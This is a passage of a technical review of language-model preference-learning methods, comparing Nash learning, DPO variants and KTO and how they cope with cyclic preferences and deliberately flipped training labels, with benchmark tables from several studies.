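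Changing the weights of the two parts between rounds did better, reaching 44.8% and 41.9%. Huang and colleagues describe this schedule as introducing complex preferences gradually. Its formula gives the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the transitive part's weight never falls below 1.58. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the Llama result to 38.7%. The best results therefore came from reducing the cyclic part's weight, although the schedule also strengthened the transitive signal.

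### Preference learning as a game

A model of cyclic preferences doesn't by itself settle what a chatbot should write, since no answer in a cycle beats all the others. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to Munos and colleagues, defines the goal through a game. Two players each choose a policy, meaning a probability for every possible answer. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each player tries to make people prefer its own answer. A policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

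$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In the sky example, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time doesn't lose on average to any other policy. Against C, for instance, it wins a third of the time when it writes A, two thirds when it writes B, and half when it writes C, which averages to one half. This mixed policy is the equilibrium of any balanced cycle. KTO, by contrast, would leave the reference model's proportions unchanged.

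A mixture can be better than a single winner because any single choice is arbitrary here. If the model always writes A, Ann always gets her favourite and Ben always gets the answer he likes least. Under the mixture, each of the three gets their favourite a third of the time. Voting theorists have studied the same solution under the name "maximal lottery". *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) attributes this connection to earlier work. If the developer knows who is asking, she can do better still by giving each person their favourite.

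The equilibrium mixture protects against the strongest opponent, but a single answer can have a better average record. In the 90/60/60 cycle, the mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. It breaks even against every rival, whereas always writing A loses to C 60% of the time. But if the rival is drawn at random from the three answers, counting a tie as half a win, always writing A wins 60% of the time and the mixture only 50%. Bradley-Terry and KTO favour the answer with the best average record.

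When one answer beats every other, the Nash equilibrium puts all its probability on that answer, so it is a mixture only if there is a cycle or a tie at the top. Even without a cycle, the equilibrium can differ from the answer that Bradley-Terry training ranks first. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, Bradley-Terry training ranked $b$ first, but the equilibrium is $a$, which 60% of people preferred to each alternative.

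A language model can approach the equilibrium by playing against itself. At each round, the ideal update raises the probability of every answer according to its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta}$$

where $\eta$ limits the size of the step. Suppose the policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The win rates are 50% for A, 38% for B and 62% for C, so the update moves probability toward C. Once C is common, B starts to win, and after that A does. The policy circles, and the guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all the rounds. A developer who keeps only the last one may catch it anywhere on the circle. Raheja and Pochhi mention a newer method, EGPO, whose final policy converges.

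A pairwise method needs a moving opponent to represent a cycle. IPO, from Azar and colleagues, also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it maximises the win rate against a fixed policy. As under Bradley-Terry, each answer then has a single score, here its average chance of beating that policy, so the objective cannot represent the cycle.

### Costs and gains of self-play

DPO and KTO can train on a fixed dataset of old feedback. Self-play methods need new samples from the model in each round and a preference model or annotator to judge them. If the judge compares the samples in pairs, the number of judgments grows quickly with the number of samples.

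In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (2024). In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o scored them along with an answer of its own. The team paired answers whose scores differed widely and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. After three rounds, length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral-7B. Replacing GPT-4o as the annotator with larger open models preserved 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. Sampling one answer per prompt instead of up to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, so sampling fewer answers may lose little.

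These gains can't come from handling cycles, because the annotator gives every answer a single score, so the training pairs can't contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues say that the theory's guarantees don't carry over to the practical procedure, which they describe as an iterative form of DPO. In separate experiments, removing the teacher's answers, removing the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs the teacher had won each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points. Every result comes from a single run. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data from the same source.

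Other variants use a different game. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has each policy compete against a population of opponents and reports consistently better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a sequential game, in which one player answers first and a second learns to write an answer that people prefer to the first player's. If the first player writes A in the sky example, the second should reply with C.

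Hosseini and colleagues instead leave the language model unchanged. Their Best-of-Nash method samples $N$ answers to a prompt, compares every pair using a preference model, calculates the equilibrium among those answers and draws an answer from it. On three datasets, this and a faster variant substantially outperformed the unmodified model, and on one of them, a summarisation dataset, they matched the win rate of fine-tuned alternatives. The number of comparisons again grows quadratically with $N$ if the preference model has to read both answers in a pair, so 16 samples require 120 comparisons for every prompt a user sends.

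### When the cycle is an error

The main objection to all these methods is that most apparent cycles may be noise. Gupta and Kumar reached that conclusion about AI judges, though Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong transitivity that sampling error couldn't explain. If the cycles are noise, a model that can't represent them has an advantage, because it has to fit each comparison consistently with the others.

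Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, with A beating B 70% of the time, B beating C 70% and A beating C 84%. A developer collects 100 judgments on each of the first two pairs, which match those rates, but only five on the third, and by chance only two of those five favour A. That happens about 3% of the time, so a large dataset will contain many such triples. A model that fits each pair separately predicts that A beats C 40% of the time, so its predictions form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same data predicts 82%, because the other 200 judgments outweigh the five.

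Uniform random flips are less of a problem for Nash learning if there are enough records. They move every preference probability closer to one half by the same factor, which scales all the payoffs equally and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. If training also penalizes drift from the reference model, that penalty would have more relative weight, as if the developer had raised beta. Flips are more harmful when there are few judgments per pair, because errors can then create a cycle that isn't in the true preferences.

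Hosseini and colleagues prove a limit on how much errors in the preference model can harm the policies their methods produce. The policy's shortfall from equilibrium is at most a constant times $\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the typical error in the preference model's probabilities and $C$ measures how rarely the original model writes some of the answers. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound in the worst case, except in the constant. $C$ is only 3 for three equally likely answers, but for exact texts it is one divided by the probability of the rarest text. That number is extremely large, so the bound guarantees little in practice.

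Real networks can't fit each pair separately, because they share parameters across thousands of prompts, and GPM uses only a few numbers per response. GPM also scored at least as well as Bradley-Terry on most of the benchmark averages, which suggests that its extra flexibility didn't cause severe overfitting there. But the cyclic datasets in both papers can't show whether a model predicts cycles that are only noise, because every cycle in them was built in deliberately. A better test would collect new judgments on triples that a trained GPM predicts are cyclic and check whether the cycles reappear.

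## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

To measure how well a training method copes with wrong labels, researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of a preference dataset's training pairs, train on the result, and test the model on unaltered data. The prompts and answers stay the same at every flip rate, so a drop in the score must come from the labels or from chance differences between runs. Because the researchers know which pairs they flipped, they can also check whether a method designed to find wrong labels does so.

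The 0% condition still contains errors, though. Im and Li cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are noisy. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing a random 20% raises the total to 35% (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) rather than 45%, because some reversals correct a mistake. The test labels are usually noisy too, so at that error rate a model that always recognised the better answer would agree with only three quarters of them.

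Random flips are as likely to reverse an obvious preference as a close one. People mostly make mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm, so 20% random flips may be worse for training than 20% ordinary mistakes. However, random flips aren't biased toward any style or opinion and average out over many records, while an annotator's preference for long answers does not. Flipping labels is also a poor way to simulate intransitive preferences, because it can't create a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when a prompt has only one pair.

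### How far DPO falls

Four studies from 2026 trained DPO on data with random flip rates that reached 30% or more. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. A reward model compared the trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means that the flips did no harm. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments. It used GPT-4.1 mini to compute win rates and a classifier called MD-Judge to measure how often harmful prompts got an unsafe answer.

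Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained the same Pythia model on Anthropic's HH data and measured how often its implied rewards favoured the chosen answer in a test pair. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, trained models with seven to eight billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. DPO's results were:

| Study and measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
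|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, win rate | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, win rate | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, attack success (lower is better) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Cho and colleagues, test-pair accuracy | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| Abas and colleagues, GSM8K | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |

(Abas and colleagues call the GSM8K scores in their noise test "win-rate", but the values without flips equal the exact-match accuracies in their main results.)

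In the second row, the flips removed most of DPO's improvement over the starting model, even though the win rate fell by little more than two points. Before preference training, Liu and colleagues' supervised model had a win rate of 41.1% and an attack success rate of 71.3%. DPO on the original labels raised the win rate by only 3.2 points and lowered attack success by 14.2. With 30% of labels flipped, the improvements were 0.8 and 2.3 points, so DPO lost about three quarters of its gain in win rate and five sixths of its gain in attack success.

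That result is compatible with the theory that random flips shrink the learned preferences without reversing them, but the GSM8K result is not. Shrinkage alone should leave a model somewhere between its starting score and its score with good labels, but DPO with 20% flips left Abas and colleagues' model below the 52.3% it scored before preference training. Memorising individual wrong solutions could push the score that low, as Liang and colleagues' summarisation experiments suggest, but Abas and colleagues do not test this.

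### What the repairs recover

Luo and colleagues compared DPO with four of its variants, using three random seeds for each flip rate. They gave Robust DPO and cDPO the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
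| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO recovered 85% of what DPO lost at a flip rate of 10%, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every rate. The mathematics predicts this direction, because cDPO's label smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk.

The last two methods treat each record separately. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each record a weight. At a weight of 1 it treats the label as correct, at one half as uninformative, and at 0 as reversed. The weight falls when the partly trained model strongly favors the response labeled worse. PLC-DPO uses the margin to estimate whether a pair is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses. Both methods kept their win rates above 50%, so they trained better models on flipped labels than DPO did on the original ones.

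These differences took time to develop. After one pass through the data, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were both at about 39%, and the other methods were all between 29.3% and 30.4%. DPO, cDPO and Robust DPO push the model in the same direction at the start of training, so their results can differ only after training has changed the model.

There is only weak evidence that the two best methods worked by finding the flipped labels. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its loss on reversed labels but spread this correction evenly across flipped and correct pairs. RW-DPO corrected flipped pairs 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as chance would predict, but it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct pairs. Despite this difference, the two methods had almost the same average win rate, 54.0% and 54.1%. Both also beat DPO by three to four points when no labels were deliberately flipped, so some of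 their advantage comes from something else, perhaps errors already in UltraFeedback.

A single record doesn't contain enough information to do much better. Suppose we know the true margin $d$ for a pair and consider a flipped and a correct label equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that even the best rule then misjudges the record with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 30% prefer B. A vote for B could come from someone in that 30%, or from someone who prefers A and chose B by mistake, and there is no way to tell which from the record.

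GAPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, has the same difficulty. It shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped. Flipped pairs were therefore overrepresented in that fifth, but 70% of the pairs in it were correctly labeled.

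### Better with flips, or better anyway?

A method can beat DPO at every flip rate without being more robust. If robustness explains its lead, that lead should widen as the flip rate rises. The table shows each method's lead over DPO in percentage points.

| Method and test | Lead with no added flips | Lead at 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO, UltraFeedback win rate | 2.8 | 20.6 |
| PLC-DPO, UltraFeedback win rate | 3.8 | 19.5 |
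| Dr. DPO, PKU-SafeRLHF win rate | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| CompassDPO, PKU-SafeRLHF win rate | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| GAPO, HH test-pair accuracy | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| TUR-DPO, GSM8K | 4.1 | 9.2 |

Only the leads on UltraFeedback and GSM8K clearly grow. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Dr. DPO and CompassDPO lost more points of win rate than DPO did, because they started with larger improvements over the supervised model. They kept about three quarters of that improvement, compared with a quarter for DPO, so they look robust by that measure. On attack success, CompassDPO worsened by 9 points, DPO by 12 and Dr. DPO by 15.

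Liu and colleagues propose an explanation for their large lead on unaltered labels. They argue that in DPO a few high-loss pairs come to dominate each batch. CompassDPO softly caps the highest losses in the batch and, after 30% of training, partly reverses a few of the pairs that the model contradicts most. In an ablation, capping alone helped more than reversing alone. This fits the view that limiting the influence of outliers through the loss matters more than correcting particular labels.

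But some of these methods may simply move the model further from the reference model in the same number of steps. On Llama-3-8B without added flips, Robust DPO had a win rate of 82.1%, DPO 69.2% and cDPO 59.5%. The gradient weight each method gives every record follows the same order, with Robust DPO highest and cDPO lowest. Handling errors already in the data could also have helped. Separating these explanations would require comparing the methods after they had drifted equally far from the reference model.

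GAPO's advantage over SimPO, which it takes its length-normalised margins from, didn't grow with noise either. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO's rate fell from 35.7% to 27.8% and SimPO's from 32.1% to 25.1%. Dr. DPO reached 27.4% with the same flips, which is too close to GAPO to tell them apart because results varied by about a point between seeds.

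TUR-DPO's lead does grow, but its formula doesn't explain why. The method breaks each answer into steps, draws a graph of which steps support which, and scores both the graph and the content. It gives less weight to a pair if the graphs are unstable, and adds the difference between the two answers' scores to DPO's margin. The uncertainty weights, which Abas and colleagues credit for the method's robustness, average the uncertainty of the two answers, so a randomly flipped pair gets the same weight as it did before the flip.

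The added score works in the wrong direction. The printed loss is

$$-w \log \sigma(d + \gamma\,\Delta r)$$

where $d$ is DPO's margin, $w$ the uncertainty weight and $\Delta r$ the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. At the start of training $d = 0$. With the default $\gamma = 1$, suppose the truly better answer scores 1 higher. A correct record then has a gradient weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, but a flipped one has $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, something else must account for the smaller fall.

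### Flips that follow a pattern

Cho and colleagues also flipped pairs according to the length of the answers, which taught the model that shorter is better. They left the test labels alone. Accuracy on the HH test pairs was:

| Share flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
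| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length lowered DPO's score by 11.6 points, nearly twice as much as flipping 40% at random. This gap is much larger than the differences of two or three points between neighbouring rows, which may be chance because DPO's scores don't fall steadily as more labels are flipped by length.

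Dr. DPO, the strongest of the established repairs on PKU-SafeRLHF, did worse than both DPO and guessing once length-based flips reached 20%. It gives most weight to records the model already finds likely. If the model picks up the length rule early, records that fit the rule gain weight, and correct records that contradict it lose weight. This would explain the collapse, though Cho and colleagues don't trace the weights in this experiment.

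KTO discounts outliers in a similar way, so the result suggests that it might do worse than DPO when annotators share a bias. This evidence is only indirect, because KTO compares each response with a reference point, not with a competing response.

GAPO held up better, though by 40% it had only caught up with DPO. Part of its advantage may come from how it measures margins. GAPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, while DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so DPO may learn a rule about length more easily. SimPO also divides by length and would have been the natural control, but the test didn't include it.

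Simulations by Luo and colleagues help explain why patterned flips are harder to repair. They generated comparisons from a known set of preferences, flipped some of them, and fitted each method 100 times in each of 12 settings and at four flip rates. With random flips, an ordinary logistic fit (the equivalent of DPO) had an error of 0.632, and RW-DPO had an error of 0.381. Nearly all of this improvement was in the size of the estimated preferences. The error in their direction was 0.383 for the logistic fit and 0.378 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.150 for a fit to the correct labels.

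Luo and colleagues then made the flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preferences. The logistic fit's error in direction rose to 0.591, and RW-DPO, the best of the methods, reduced it only to 0.566. So the methods mostly restored the strength of preferences that the model had already learned in roughly the right direction. When the flips made the direction itself wrong, the methods corrected very little, even though they had all been tuned on clean validation data.

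Flipping-aware DPO, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2026, is designed to model such patterns explicitly. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method uses logistic regression on features of each pair to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if this model of the errors is correct. A developer who suspects a length bias can include length as a feature, but the method can't adjust for biases that the features don't cover.

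### Theory for short training runs

Most analyses of noisy labels describe the best-fitting model, which developers rarely train long enough to reach. Im and Li instead study early training, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their simplified setting has two kinds of prompt, each with its own correct one-token answer, and the model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around two directions. They count an error only when the trained model favours the wrong answer to a new prompt, not when it favours the right answer by a smaller margin.

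If the clusters are far enough apart, they prove that the error rate stays close to zero, with high probability, for any flip rate $\varepsilon$ up to

$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of records, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the prompts cluster (it is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in TUR-DPO). The second term is how far the flip rate must stay from 50%. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 records shrinks the square root from 0.083 to 0.011. Reducing $\gamma$ from 2 to 0.1 raises the fraction in front of it from 2 to 21, and offsetting that takes more than 100 times as many records. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to calculate a safe flip rate for a particular dataset.

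The result holds for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, and for any other smooth pairwise loss that slopes downward at a margin of zero and has bounded curvature. The bounded sigmoid loss, whose slope at zero is −1/4, meets both conditions, so bounded and unbounded losses have essentially the same guarantee in short runs. Any advantage of the bounded loss should appear later, when margins are wide and DPO starts to weight contradicted records much more heavily than the rest.

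To check the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, collections of statements that each express a trait or behaviour. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC with different shares of flipped labels. Accuracy decayed differently depending on how the data were distributed, in line with the theorem. They also confirmed that the model's representations of the statements cluster closely around a common direction. This setting is much simpler than open-ended chat, where two answers can differ in hundreds of tokens and a network has more to memorise.

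### KTO and corrupted data

None of the four flip experiments includes KTO. Cho et al. and Abas et al. both compared KTO with DPO on unaltered data but left it out of their noise tests. The closest substitute is SymPO's sigmoid loss, which beat DPO in tests by Nishimori et al., both with and without flips. SymPO uses pairs, though, so its results support the shape of KTO's loss but not its use of binary labels.

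Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, used KTO on deliberately damaged data, but they damaged the answers and kept the labels correct. They asked each model to rewrite good answers to include a factual or arithmetical mistake, a logical flaw, or a fabrication. They then trained with KTO, using the original answers as desirable examples and the damaged ones as undesirable. This is close to the opposite of label noise, because the rewriting makes it more certain that an answer labelled undesirable is bad.

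The comparison was with KTO on ordinary UltraFeedback labels, where the undesirable example is a lower-rated answer to the same prompt and may still be quite good. The scores below are averages over tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming, knowledge and truthfulness.

| Model | Before KTO | KTO, ordinary negatives | KTO, damaged negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
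| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

Rao and colleagues chose KTO partly because, they say, it reduces the impact of negative samples in real-world scenarios. Their results can't confirm this because every trained model used KTO. If anything, the gains suggest that KTO is sensitive to the quality of its undesirable examples. They fit the concern that converting pairs to binary labels marks many decent answers as bad, although the damaged answers also differ from the ordinary ones in style and in the skills they exercise. The improvement was also uneven, as Llama-3-8B gained 16 points on one truthfulness measure but lost nearly 5 on reasoning.

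### A more decisive experiment

A direct test of the claim for KTO would vary the labels and the loss separately, on the same prompts and answers:

| Labels | Logarithmic loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | DPO | SymPO |
| Binary, converted from the pairs | KTO with a log-sigmoid value | KTO |
| Binary, collected natively | KTO with a log-sigmoid value | KTO |

The native labels would have to come from the same pool of annotators as the pairs, with each person judging one answer at a time. Comparing native with converted labels before adding any flips would show whether how annotators are asked matters. Comparing the two columns would show the effect of the loss function.

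The team would then flip training labels at rates from 0% to 40%, once at random and once according to length. Reversing a preference pair makes both of the binary labels converted from it wrong, so the team would need to flip the same share of native binary labels. The two kinds of binary data would still differ slightly, because errors in converted labels occur in pairs, while errors in native labels are independent.

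Testing the effect of cycles requires at least three answers per prompt and a control with the same number of wrong labels. In a triple where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, reversing the verdict on A and C creates a cycle. Reversing the verdict on A and B instead changes just as many labels but produces the ranking B, A, C. A and C usually differ more in quality than A and B, so the control should reverse pairs that are adjacent in their ranking but have an equally wide quality gap, perhaps from other triples. If KTO beat DPO by more on the cyclic data than on the control, that would be evidence of an advantage specific to intransitive data. Under the win-share argument, we would expect no such difference.

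Researchers cannot plant a cycle in thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. To test native labels, the team could instead look for triples of answers that people still prefer in a cycle after repeated comparisons, collect separate judgments of the same answers, and see which answer people rate highest.

Each method would need its own search over beta and the learning rate, since KTO's best learning rate is usually several times DPO's. A realistic search would use validation labels with the same faults as the training labels. With random flips at rate $e$, a model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

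$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

so the better model still comes out ahead on average. At 30% flips, however, true accuracies of 65% and 63% become 56.0% and 55.2%, and telling them apart takes at least six times as many validation pairs. With length-based flips, the search may select whichever settings learn the bias best. A second search on clean labels would show how much of a method's failure comes from tuning.

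The results should include the model's score before preference training, to show whether flipped labels made the model worse or only reduced its gains, and its drift from the reference model, to distinguish robustness from faster learning. Several seeds are necessary because even three-seed results can be imprecise. RW-DPO's win rate at 30% flips, for example, had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. People should judge the final answers both singly and in pairs, because Bansal and colleagues found that a test can favour the training method that shares its format. Each method should be trained for one pass and for several, since the theory predicts that the two losses will behave alike early on and differ once the model can memorise individual records.

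## Comparisons of KTO and DPO on ordinary feedback data

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on most of their tests, which they attributed to noise and intransitivity in public preference datasets. Their experiments can't confirm this explanation because none of them measured or varied the number of wrong labels. If the explanation is right, further tests should show that KTO leads whenever both methods train on the same noisy labels. Its lead should be largest after DPO has trained long enough to memorise mistakes, and it should shrink when the labels are nearly free of errors.

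### The 2024 results

The broadest comparison covered four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained on a mixture of three public collections of human preferences (Anthropic's HH, OpenAssistant and SHP), which KTO received as split pairs. Some runs began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good example answers, and others skipped this step. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with preferred answers from the dataset, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

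After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed comparably at every model size. Without it, KTO outperformed DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

Another experiment, like the test of KTO's value function, trained the Zephyr model for a single pass over UltraFeedback. The last column below shows results for KTO when it was trained on only one response from each pair.

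| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

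KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is large but imprecise. Every GSM8K score in this set of runs is a multiple of half a point, as it would be if the test had 200 questions. In that case, KTO solved 107 and DPO 80, and a 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 23 points. The methods were nearly level on MMLU and HumanEval, and DPO led standard KTO by 5.3 points on TyDi QA. Errors in the training labels don't obviously explain why KTO did so much better in mathematics while DPO did better on multilingual questions.

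Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant. GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's answer in 60.0% of cases after DPO and 65.2% after KTO. KTO reached 63.1% when trained with one response per prompt and 72% less data. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points at 90% confidence, and the paper reports that the gap between DPO and standard KTO is not significant.

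The gap between KTO and DPO was wider with human judges. Workers at a data-annotation company compared 214 answers from each model with the dataset's answers. They preferred KTO's answer 72.9% of the time (156 wins) and DPO's 62.1% of the time (133 wins). The difference is significant at the 5% level. The workers didn't compare the two models' answers with each other, and the researchers had removed questions that needed special expertise, such as coding. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the gap widened because fitting preferences is not the same as maximising utility, which could explain the result even if every label were correct.

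### Same labels, different gaps

KTO clearly outperformed DPO only on Llama models trained without supervised fine-tuning. Wrong labels alone can't explain this difference, since the models with and without fine-tuning used the same preference labels.

Response length is a more direct explanation. Without supervised fine-tuning, models trained with DPO wrote much longer responses, rambled and invented conversations with the user, while KTO kept responses at roughly their original length. GPT-4 was instructed to consider conciseness when judging responses, so rambling would have lost DPO some wins however accurate the training labels were. In one published sample, Llama-30B invents extra turns of conversation even after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so this problem may have affected other comparisons too.

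DPO could cause this rambling even with perfect labels. It can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and raise that of text nobody judged, as in the worst case of the February theorem on contradictory labels. It is uncertain whether this caused the rambling in these runs.

The Pythia results also fit poorly with the noise explanation, since those models trained on the same data and showed no significant gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the difference emerges only in models with enough capacity. That would fit the noise explanation, provided that only high-capacity models memorise mistakes. But the gap was significant for Llama-7B and not for Pythia-12B, so capacity can't simply mean parameter count.

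The timing of the Zephyr result doesn't fit well either. The 13.5-point gap appeared after one pass, when the model had seen each record only once and had little chance to memorise individual errors. Under Im and Li's theory, a bounded loss has no special advantage that early. The gap therefore suggests that something else contributed.

Strict intransitivity is an even less likely cause on UltraFeedback, because preferences based on GPT-4's overall scores can't form a cycle. The labels can still be wrong, and GPT-4 may have favoured some styles regardless of quality.

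In the same paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested binary labels without KTO. They trained the Pythia and Llama models with an offline version of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse. So replacing comparisons with binary labels brought no general advantage on these datasets.

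### Learning rates, label weights and the reference point

The 2024 comparisons mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method. This may have understated KTO's lead, because KTO's best rate is usually several times higher. However, the default came from earlier work on DPO and may have been too high or too low for DPO on these models. If it was too high, KTO could have scored better just by drifting less. Testing both methods at several learning rates would show whether the default understated or overstated KTO's lead.

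KTO may also have made more updates than DPO. Splitting $n$ pairs produces $2n$ examples, and the paper used a batch size of 32 throughout. If a DPO batch held 32 pairs and a KTO batch held 32 single responses, KTO updated the model twice as often in one pass. In the run with one response per prompt, which removes this advantage, KTO's lead over DPO falls from 13.5 to 10.0 points on GSM8K and from 8.5 to 5.8 on BBH. Extra updates and data could therefore explain part of the lead but not most of it.

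The reference point also accounts for some of KTO's performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed $z_0$ at zero, KTO lost 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, although its AlpacaEval win rate hardly changed. Replacing the bounded value function with a log-sigmoid, as described earlier, lowered both reasoning scores considerably more. Neither change altered the labels, so these results show that both components helped KTO, but not that they helped by suppressing noise.

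KTO can weight desirable and undesirable examples differently, which helps when a dataset has many more of one than the other. To test whether KTO needs matched pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B and raised the weight on the rest. When only a tenth remained, they set that weight, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33. KTO still beat DPO, which is good evidence that it doesn't need matched pairs. The experiment provides little evidence about noise, because random deletion leaves the share of wrong labels within each class unchanged. DPO may also have been easy to beat, since Llama-7B is one of the models on which it did poorly without supervised fine-tuning.

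A fair comparison has to account for KTO's extra settings. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each method its own search range and lists three hyperparameters for KTO, beta and the two label weights, while DPO has only beta. If a team tries five values of each, KTO gets 125 combinations and DPO gets five, and the best of 125 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of five even if the methods are equally good. Giving both methods the same number of trials and using a separate dataset for the final test would avoid this.

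*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the same concern about its own baselines. Its proposed method, EXPO, outperformed KTO on Anthropic's HH dataset, even though KTO had extra hyperparameters. Under the noise explanation, KTO should do well on HH, because more than a quarter of the dataset's labels may be noisy. But losing to EXPO doesn't show that KTO would lose to DPO, and the result comes from EXPO's developers.

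### Later comparisons in chat and diffusion models

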